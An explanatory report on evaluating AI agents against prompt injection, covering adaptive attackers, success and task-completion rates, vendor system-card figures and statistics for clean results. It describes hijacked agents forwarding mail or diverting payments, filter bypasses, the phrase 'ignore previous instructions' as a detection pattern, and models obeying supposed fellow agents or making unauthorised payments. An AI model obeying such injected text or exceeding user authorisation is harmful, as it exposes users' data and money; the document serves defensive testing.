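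One test used 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Because the action was harmless, the model could not refuse just because it recognised a crime, so the test measured only whether it obeyed outside instructions. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 20 tries each, or 320 per scenario.

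The strongest attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model. When Argon was also the target, it resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after all 320. The other six targets were three smaller Gemini models and three open-weight models from Chinese developers, and none of them resisted in more than 10 scenarios after 320 tries.

The attacker's ability mattered as much as the number of tries. When Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 tries, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score.

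These rates are for models without the safety classifiers and other outside protections that Google can add. The goals were also harmless, whereas real attackers want harmful results, which a model has more reason to refuse. In a side experiment closer to a deployed product, the team attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections on, using AgentDojo's scenarios and only 25 tries each, and succeeded in 6 of 80. Attacks on the same model had succeeded in 99 of the 100 harmless-goal scenarios. The attacker, the goals and the budget also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the protections alone.

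### When an agent resists by doing nothing

An email assistant that never opened a message would have an attack success rate of zero. For this reason, a tester has to measure whether the agent still does its job. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, define three rates that belong together:

- **Task success without attack** is the share of runs on clean content in which the agent completes the user's request.
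- **Task success under attack** is the share of runs on content containing an attack in which it completes the user's request.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of those same attacked runs in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Task success under attack and attack success can overlap, because a hijacked assistant may forward private mail and still deliver a good summary. For an unprotected agent built on Google's small Gemma 4 model, Dhouib and colleagues report 64.0% task success under attack and a 39.5% attack success rate. These add up to 103.5%, so in at least 3.5% of attacked runs the agent completed the user's task and the attack also succeeded. A deployer should also ask for the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed, which neither rate gives.

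A test must measure task success both on clean content and under attack, because a filter can lower either one. Adding PromptGuard 2 to the Gemma agent cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1% and left task success on clean content at 84.5%, but task success under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. The filter probably withheld the useful part of a poisoned message along with the injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks on an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.0%, but task success on clean content fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

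An agent's standing instructions can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues first tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, the attack success rate was zero. In the logs, the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out some detail, so the researchers added a prompt telling it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. The 1.5% and 97.6% in the table come from tests with that prompt.

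Asking first protects against attacks if the deployer keeps the default prompt and someone is there to answer. The zero then applies to the configuration in use, at least for the attacks in those trials. It no longer applies once someone tells the agent to stop asking questions, which an office might do in the first week so that its summaries can run unattended.

An attack success rate of zero can also result from the test itself. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on office tasks never succeeded, with or without a defence, so those tasks could not show whether the defence worked. The follow-up checks are a good model for investigating other zero results. They confirmed that the injection reached the agent and that the agent could carry out three of the six harmful goals when asked directly. The agent, a small model, had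 read the injection but just answered the user's question. On banking and workplace-chat tasks, where users asked it to act, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 19% and 58% of the time. This suggests that summarising may be safer than acting, but the evidence is thin because the model was weak and CAISI's attackers had an 81% success rate on office tasks against a stronger one.

### Matching the test to the deployment

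The test should use the tools, permissions and surrounding software of the baseline configuration. *INFUSE* (2026) reran attacks that had compromised agents in one harness in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Some attacks still worked, but fewer than before, so an attack success rate measured in one harness cannot be assumed to hold in another. A sandbox test also cannot show whether a stolen file would get past the deployer's own controls on outgoing traffic.

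A test's ordinary tasks must exercise the same controls as its attacks. *LivePI* (2026) reports a two-layer defence that reduced attack success to 0%, with a block rate of 0.11% on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. But the paper acknowledges that many of the tools in those tasks fell outside the defence's custom rules. The low block rate is therefore weak evidence that the defence would rarely block ordinary tasks in a deployment where the rules covered every tool.

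The test should also use realistic user requests, including vague ones, because vague requests are riskier. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. A tester who gives the email assistant only precise requests will underestimate how often attacks succeed when staff write "deal with whatever came in overnight".

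The list of harmful results a test checks for needs as much care as its list of attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) argues that resisting attacks aimed at selected outcomes does not show that an agent will resist attacks aimed at others, and draws attention to outcomes close to the user's own task. For example, an attacker might change only one bank account number in the assistant's summary. A test that checks only for forwarded mail would count that run as safe.

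At least some of the scenarios should be new to the model and its developer. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on two older, small models succeeded more often on newly generated cases than on the original benchmark's. The success rate was 25% rather than 5% for a Llama model, and 45% rather than 0% for GPT-4o mini. The new cases also had different tasks and goals, so the paper describes the difference but does not claim to have found its cause. Memorisation of the original cases would produce the same pattern, and a deployer who relies only on a public benchmark cannot rule it out. Writing private scenarios is the simple remedy, provided nobody gives them to the developer for training before the test.

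Before the test starts, someone should set the attempt budget and define what counts as a successful attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which covers agents that browse the web, defines success in advance and resets the sandbox to the same starting point before every try. Without the reset, an early attempt could change the files or messages a later one encounters. Giving the budget only as a number of tries is not enough, because 150 tries by a weak attacker and 150 by a strong one gave different results against Argon. The record should also name the attacking model, or state how many people took part and for how long.

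A person should check a sample of the attacks scored as failures as well as those scored as successes. The automated judge in *INFUSE* undercounted compromises compared with human reviewers on 219 items. Adaptive testing can also cause overcounting, because an attacker that learns from a judge's scores may find text that fools the judge without compromising the agent. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out. Strict matching made little difference in the fixed tests by Zhang and colleagues, where counting harmful actions with wrong or missing details raised no model's rate by more than 6.2 percentage points.

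### Who should run the test

The tester decides how hard to try in an adaptive test, whereas a static test fixes this with its list of attacks. A tester who wants a low attack success rate can therefore get one by stopping early, without misreporting anything. Had Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 150 tries, they would have reported 13 broken scenarios for Argon instead of 34. For this reason, an evaluator should have nothing to lose if the agent fails. The competitions go further by paying for successful attacks, which gives people a reason to keep trying.

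The retests by Nasr and colleagues show how much a result can change when outsiders run the test. They do not isolate the effect of independence, because the new team also used stronger attacks than the original evaluations had. Knowing who employs the testers is also not enough to judge their independence. Google employees were on that team, yet Google's own filter, Model Armor, was among the filters that failed more than 90% of the time.

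Researchers who propose a defence usually compare it with others, and the details of those comparisons matter. Zhang and colleagues found that their method, which shows outside text to the model as an image, cut attack success to 3.6%, a lower rate than with any of three other defences. They note that they used the same three attacks throughout and did not optimise any of them against a particular defence. Dhouib and colleagues' training method reduced attack success on the Gemma agent from 39.5% to 1.0%, but they tested it against AgentDojo's static attacks.

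A developer's own testing is still useful. Nasr and colleagues recommend it because the people who built a defence are often best placed to find its weak points. A high failure rate reported by a developer is easy to believe because it goes against the developer's interest, but a low one needs confirmation from an outside firm, or at least from an internal team whose managers are not responsible for the launch.

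### Does the tester know too much?

One could object that hardly any real attacker has the advantages these tests grant. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, a long-standing convention in security research. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker make unlimited queries and see the agent's responses. A stranger who writes to the email assistant may know only an address, and will probably never see what the assistant did with the message.

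The objection is partly right, and two experiments suggest how much inside information helps an attacker. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with a dummy request, to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. The search-based attacker beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Most of the attacker's success therefore needed no inside information, although it still had many tries and feedback on each. A little information can matter more against a robust model. A weaker attacker succeeded against Argon in 8 of 100 scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning, and in none without that access.

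A test may overstate the danger if it gives the tester more opportunity to practise than a real attacker would have. If the email assistant is on general sale, an attacker can buy a copy, study it, and send the victim only the message that worked, so the tester's advantages are realistic. If a company has built the assistant for itself, with private instructions and tools that outsiders cannot see, an attacker has to guess more and gets fewer chances. Even so, the underlying model is usually available to anyone, and CAISI's attacks also worked in environments they had not been written for.

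The weight a deployer gives each rate should also depend on who is likely to attack. A small firm that expects only mass mailings of copied injections might reasonably give more weight to the rate for known attacks, as long as the list is recent. That would be a mistake for a bank, or for any agent that could cause a disaster with a single error, because someone has good reason to put effort into attacking it. The small firm's risk can also change without warning, because once a skilled attacker devises a new attack, others can copy it. Testers can help both kinds of deployer by reporting the rate for known attacks separately from the rate for adaptive ones.

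## What developers report for the agents of 2026

A small firm that wants to buy the email assistant is unlikely to pay experts to attack it for a week. It will usually depend on the system card, in which the model's developer describes its own tests. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that had published figures on prompt injection. OpenAI then published rates for GPT-5.6 in August and for GPT-6 Astra in September. Buyers can now read figures from two large developers, but few of those figures can be compared directly.

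### The published rates

Most of the rates below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Opus 4.6 rates come from VentureBeat, which took them from that model's system card. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra. They have their own browser and access to the user's email and other apps.

Two of the attackers are automated. Shade is a tool from Gray Swan, and GPT-Red is OpenAI's attacking model. "Saved attacks" are successful attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, run again on a new model. Anthropic has two layers of safeguards. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

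| Model | Date (2026) | Setting | Attacker | Attempt budget | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (on GPT-6 Astra) | 29 September | Email | GPT-Red, revising each email | 2,638 in total | Confirmation policy; others not specified | 0% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Third-party content | GPT-Red | Not specified | Not specified | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Coding, tool use, computer use | 1,810 saved attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
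| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | Off / auto mode | 3.70% / 0% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Computer use | Shade, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off / probes | 0.54% / 0.25% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Coding | Shade, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | Off / probes | 0.56% / 0.18% of attempts |
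| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Coding, tool use, computer use | 1,130 saved attacks | 15 per scenario | Off | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Computer use | Adaptive | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Constrained coding | Adaptive | 200 | Off | 0% |

The Opus 5 rates are for the model with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the model's reasoning before it answers. The rate "within 15 attempts" is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. A firm considering a later model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, needs the figures for that model.

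### How much the setting matters

The results for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, show how misleading one overall rate would be. When the model had no safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% in the browser. The attackers also differed, so the setting does not explain all of this difference. Professional red-teamers carried out the browser attacks, while the coding attacks came from a Shade attacker that Anthropic had tuned on older models and ran on the new ones without further tuning.

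Comparing models within one setting avoids this problem, but the ranking changes between settings. In the browser without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four Claude models, at 0.93%. It also had the lowest rate in coding. In computer use, it failed in 2.25% of attempts with thinking and 6.04% without, while Opus 5 failed in less than 0.6% in both cases. A firm choosing between the two should therefore first consider what the agent will do.

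The effect of thinking also varies by setting. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.8 failed less often in coding (7.03% of attempts, versus 17.44% with it off) but more often in the browser (31.5% versus 17.8%).

OpenAI's card contains a similar warning, but it is in the alignment section, where someone looking for injection rates might miss it. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and a simulated message board with improper instructions from supposed fellow agents, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52% of the runs in which it found the board. The same model failed only 3.77% of the time on OpenAI's ordinary test of indirect injection, so a model that ignores commands hidden in a webpage may still follow instructions that appear to come from a fellow agent. Astra never carried out the action, but GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same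 family, did so in 11% of runs.

### Anthropic's models from February to July

The clearest improvement is in computer use. For Opus 4.6 with 200 attempts, VentureBeat gives figures of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which match 11/14 and 8/14. The July card has 14 computer-use scenarios, so the February figures are probably the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. If the scenarios were the same, the number broken without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5. With safeguards, the number stayed at 8 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, then fell to 1 for Opus 5.

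The coding figures seem to show the opposite. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in February, while the July card gives 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5. The increase is more likely due to a harder test than to the models becoming easier to hijack. The February result was for a constrained coding environment, and the July results cover 40 scenarios that an attacker had trained on.

Developers also drop tests that their models have mastered. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. This is sensible because a test that every model passes can't be used to distinguish between them, but it interrupts the record of scores across releases. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8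 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 63% within 100 attempts that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives for an earlier model on an earlier test.

Comparisons are most reliable within one card, where the developer has run old and new models on the same scenarios. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every setting Anthropic tested this way. With thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5, compared with 81 against Opus 4.8.

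### What safeguards add

The label "safeguards on" covers protections of very different strength. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, probes cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded by about 70% in coding, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but by only 28% in computer use, from 7.14% to 5.11%. Auto mode cut the success rate of browser attacks on the same model from 31.5% to 0.08%.

The version of the safeguards also matters. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment against Claude Opus 4.5. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A baseline described only as "vendor's safeguards enabled" could have referred to either the 7.6% or the 1.4% result.

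Probes barely reduced the attack success rate for Mythos 5 in coding, from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 successes in 8,000 attempts to about 33. The number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance, because one success in 200 attempts is enough to count a scenario as broken. Anthropic gives chance as the explanation for a smaller rise in the computer-use rate of Opus 5 without thinking, which came from a single extra success in 2,800 attempts.

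Which column applies depends on what the deployer buys. Anthropic runs probes in many of its products and offers auto mode in some. A company that connects the bare model to its own mail server should assume the rate without safeguards applies until it confirms that it receives the same protections.

A safeguard can also matter less as the model improves. OpenAI tested a policy on when to ask the user before acting, using workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it. The policy lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates do not predict everyday use. They also mostly measure how often the model oversteps what the user authorised, rather than how often prompt injection succeeds.

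### Direct and indirect injection at OpenAI

OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of indirect ones. For Astra, OpenAI reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so the corresponding success rates are 0.01% and 0.21%. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the email assistant, and a buyer who quoted Sol's direct rate instead would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 75.

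The indirect rates look excellent, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist an automated red-teaming agent, then tested it with GPT-Red evaluations, so Astra may have learned to resist this attacker in particular. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own test, but only by a factor of about three on the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses attacks found by people (from 27.0% to 8.5% within 15 attempts). Counting failures over 15 attempts narrows the gap between models somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the difference between the two tests.

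The other reason is that OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect test, per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's card, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. However, OpenAI itself reports a worse figure for Sol, 27.0% on a larger set of attacks, so there is no sign that Anthropic exaggerated. Luna may be better at resisting GPT-Red and worse at resisting people. A firm that chose Luna for its score on OpenAI's test could end up with the model that human attackers find easiest to hijack.

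The tests of dots are the closest published match to the email assistant. In one, OpenAI ran 100 simulations, and in each a dot received 334 ordinary emails and 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. The attacks were designed to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments, and GPT-Red had information about the dot's tools and its policy on asking for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the other test, GPT-Red revised a single email based on the dot's responses, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

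Human testers had more success. They found dots resistant to hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and every attempt to send data from a company address to a Gmail address failed. But they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain, but says the successful attacks were hard to reproduce and usually required elaborate preparation, with either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several channels.

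The zeros still suggest that a mass mailing of machine-written injections would rarely work. They are weaker evidence about a patient person who impersonates a colleague. OpenAI gives no success rate for its human testers, so a buyer can't tell how often such a person would succeed.

### Why 8.5% and 2.0% are not a fair comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI both report a Gray Swan result for indirect injection within 15 attempts, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. These figures are not directly comparable because the two companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, chosen because they worked against many models. OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April.

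GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's larger set may be harder, or the two tests may have used different versions of Sol or different safeguards. If the set is harder, Opus 5 might score worse on it than the 2.0% it scored on Anthropic's.

The difference in safeguards, however, favors Astra, because its 8.5% is for a version with safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. Anthropic tested other developers' models through their public services, with whatever protections those included. Attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol, and about a third as often against Astra as against Sol. Opus 5 therefore probably resists such attacks better than Astra, but the size of the difference can't be reliably estimated until someone tests both models on the same set of attacks under the same conditions.

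The benchmark is also a static test, and a model's score depends on whether it was included in the competition that supplied the attacks. Anthropic warns that its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the others because people developed some of the attacks against that model.

### Is injection in the browser nearly solved?

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a hopeful conclusion from the fact that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that injection might never be fully solved.

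The best evidence for this view covers more models than Opus 5. Anthropic ran the same scenarios with auto mode on for four models, testing three of them both with and without thinking. Across these seven configurations, two of about 9,000 attempts succeeded, both against Opus 4.8. None succeeded against Mythos 5, although almost 30% did without auto mode. The test was also demanding in some respects. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, kept them out of training, and used a program to check whether each injection had worked.

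The same evidence shows that the zero result comes mainly from auto mode, not from the model. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking and in 15 without thinking. Anyone who runs Opus 5 in their own browser tool gets the model without auto mode. Some customers of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in the test, also run without auto mode, because it is optional. They still have probes, which Cowork always runs, but Anthropic's comparison did not include probes alone.

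The attackers had only ten attempts at each scenario, against 200 in the coding and computer-use tests, and so few attempts can miss real weaknesses. Anthropic says its attackers refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but does not specify whether they could practise against auto mode itself. That matters because auto mode relies on detecting attacks, as did the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the classifier independently. This is a good design, but an attacker who knew about both could write a message meant to get past the probes and request an action that looks harmless enough to pass the classifier.

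Anthropic also doesn't report a task completion rate alongside the zero result, so readers can't tell how much ordinary work auto mode blocked. In computer use, which resembles browsing, the attacker still succeeded in one of 14 scenarios with probes on.

A firm that uses Claude Cowork with auto mode on, for browsing similar to the test scenarios, has good reason to expect few successful injections from attackers of this kind. But the result covers only one company's product, a fixed set of scenarios and ten tries at each, which is far too little to show that anyone has nearly solved injection for browser agents in general.

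### Who has checked the figures

No outside body has confirmed the zeros. Anthropic ran the browser test itself, and OpenAI ran the GPT-Red tests of dots. Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a bug bounty, in which members of the public attacked the latest model for rewards, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when that model's card came out.

The Gray Swan benchmark comes closer to an independent check. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan carried out the evaluation of Astra. Anthropic describes the testing of Opus 5 as its own, although the attacks came from outside. Gray Swan works with both companies and supplies the Shade tool that Anthropic uses, so it is not a disinterested examiner. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues on Gray Swan's earlier competition had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the UK and US government institutes. Government involvement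 makes it harder for a developer to shape the benchmark in its own favour, but it is not a government test of a product.

Google has no obvious interest in making Claude look good, so its tests provide a further check on Anthropic's figures. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that saved attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against some Claude models, which is consistent with the 0.2% per attempt that Anthropic reports for Opus 5.

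For some models, the only figure in this comparison comes from a competitor's test. Anthropic reported the 16.5% within 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result on that version of the benchmark for any model outside Anthropic's family. The DeepMind study's rates for Gemini models come mostly from a very different kind of test, so they cannot be compared with the rates in the table. A firm considering a Meta or Google model should ask the developer for rates in its own setting, with safeguards off and on.

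Developers' summaries are no substitute for the full cards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate. The full card gives rates, but its 8.5% rate combines coding, tool use and computer use. A buyer of the email assistant needs the rate for tool use alone, measured with the exact safeguards that will protect the inbox.

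## From a measured rate to an expected number of compromises

Suppose the firm gets that figure and learns that 0.5% of attack emails succeed against the assistant. It still can't tell whether to expect one compromise a year or a hundred, because that depends on how often people attack the assistant and how many tries they get. The 0.5% is also only an estimate.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

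P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the email assistant, a 0.5% success rate per attempt means a 36% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. But *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that this arithmetic may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests of unequal difficulty.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025 show how much that caveat matters. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. Anthropic also attacked the model with Shade, and the formula overstates those results by even more:

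| Test of Claude Opus 4.5, without safeguards in the Shade tests | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Shade, coding, thinking on | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Shade, coding, thinking off | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Shade, computer use, thinking off | 0.71% | 200 | 76% | 28.6% |

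The reported figures are well below what the formula predicts. They should be above it, because Shade revises its attacks as it goes, which should make later attempts more successful.

The most likely reason is that the formula uses one value of p for every scenario, while real scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. But the attackers break only one scenario in ten, however long they continue.

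Such a mix reproduces the Gray Swan figures almost exactly. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the overall success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Other mixes would fit too, so this does not prove that any scenario was safe, but it shows why the average is a poor guide to any single scenario. In a breakable scenario, an attacker would have a 54% chance of success with ten attempts and would almost certainly succeed with a hundred.

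*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found the same structure in data on repeated attempts to make several models answer 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts as the formula requires. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on any one attempt. The exception was a small Llama model, which eventually answered every request, so no hard cases remained to slow the average.

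Single-attempt success rates can even rank attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1 mini. The method that succeeded less often on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

For the email assistant, it is therefore better to measure the rate at the number of attempts a real attacker could make than to calculate it from single attempts. Where that is too expensive, evaluators should apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results.

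### What a clean result proves

A tester who makes n attempts and sees no success has not shown that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were p, a clean run of n independent attempts would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, and to treat any higher rate as implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

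The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Applied to some of the clean results in the developers' reports, with a small test of 20 for comparison, the limits are:

| Clean result | What it counts | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Trials in a small test | 14% |
| 0 of 129 | Browser scenarios, Claude Opus 5 with auto mode | 2.3% |
| 0 of 1,290 | Attempts in the same browser test | 0.23% |
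| 0 of 2,638 | Attempts with one revised email, OpenAI's dots | 0.11% |
| 0 of 16,600 | Attack emails in simulated inboxes, OpenAI's dots | 0.018% |

Other methods give slightly different limits. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives 16.1% for 0 of 20. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard approximation that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at only one.

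Two rows of the table describe the same browser test, yet their limits differ by a factor of ten. Counting attempts would be correct only if ten attempts at one scenario provided as much information as one attempt at each of ten scenarios. They provide less because all ten share the same page, user request and tools. If one of those features makes the scenario safe, all ten attempts will fail for the same reason. Rashidi ran agents at temperature zero, where a model picks the most likely next token each time, and got nearly the same output on every run. Under those conditions, sending the same message a hundred times provides little more information than sending it once.

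Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as households, correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten attempts per scenario and ρ at 0.5, the 1,290 browser attempts count as about 235 independent ones, and the upper limit is 1.3%. ρ can't be estimated from a result with no successes, so a cautious reader would count scenarios rather than attempts. The same caution applies to the dots, whose 16,600 attack emails arrived in 100 simulated inboxes. If each inbox counts as one observation, the upper limit is 3% rather than 0.018%.

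A run in which the agent never reached the attack is also not evidence that the agent can resist it. Rashidi hid an injection in the output of one of the first five tool calls of an agent built on GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each position. Attacks succeeded in 60% of runs at the first position and in none at the fourth or fifth. But the agent had usually finished its task before the later positions, and it reached the injection in only four of the 20 runs at the fourth position and one of the 20 at the fifth. No successes in four attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as 53%, and no successes in one attempt is consistent with a rate as high as 95%.

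These limits account only for chance. They hold only if the test attacks resemble the ones the agent will face, so they can fail against a stronger attacker. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, weaker attackers broke none of 100 scenarios with Gemini 4 Argon, which implies an upper limit of 3%, but the strongest attacker broke 13 of the same scenarios.

### From exposure to compromises

Exposure is the number of times in a given period that the deployed agent reads content controlled by an attacker. Multiplying it by the success rate gives the expected number of compromises:

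compromises per year = tasks per year × share of tasks that meet an attack × share of attacks that succeed

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, one task in 1,000 meets an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. The agents meet ten attacks a day, or 3,650 a year, and the company should expect about 18 compromises a year, or one every 20 days. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Case | Tasks per day | Tasks that meet an attack | Attacks that succeed | Compromises per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
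|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 18 | Over 99.9% |
| Small office | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.18 | 17% |
| Rarer attacks | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.18 | 17% |
| More robust agent | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 1.8 | 84% |
| Weaker agent | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 183 | Over 99.9% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the expected number of compromises. It assumes that compromises happen independently of each other.

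The expected number of compromises is proportional to each input, so an agent that is ten times more robust will be compromised just as often on average if it meets ten times as many attacks. A good test might establish the success rate to within a factor of a few, but a company that has never looked for attacks in its incoming content could be wrong about exposure by a factor of a hundred. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate then comes from exposure, and further red-teaming would do little to reduce it.

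The same arithmetic shows that a clean test proves little for a busy agent. A result of 0 out of 129 is compatible with an attack success rate of 2.3%, which in the starting case would mean 84 compromises a year. A tester would need about 11,000 independent clean trials to bring the upper limit below one compromise a year.

A single success rate also won't apply to every attacker. Of the 3,650 attacks in the starting case, suppose 99% are copies of well-known injections, which succeed 0.05% of the time, and 1% come from people who have studied the agent, whose attacks succeed 20% of the time. The copies would cause about two compromises a year and the skilled attackers about seven. A company that measured only the success rate of known attacks and applied it to all 3,650 would miss most of its risk. It should estimate exposure and success separately for each kind of attacker it expects and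 add the results.

### How often attacks happen

The most detailed count of real injections covers the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

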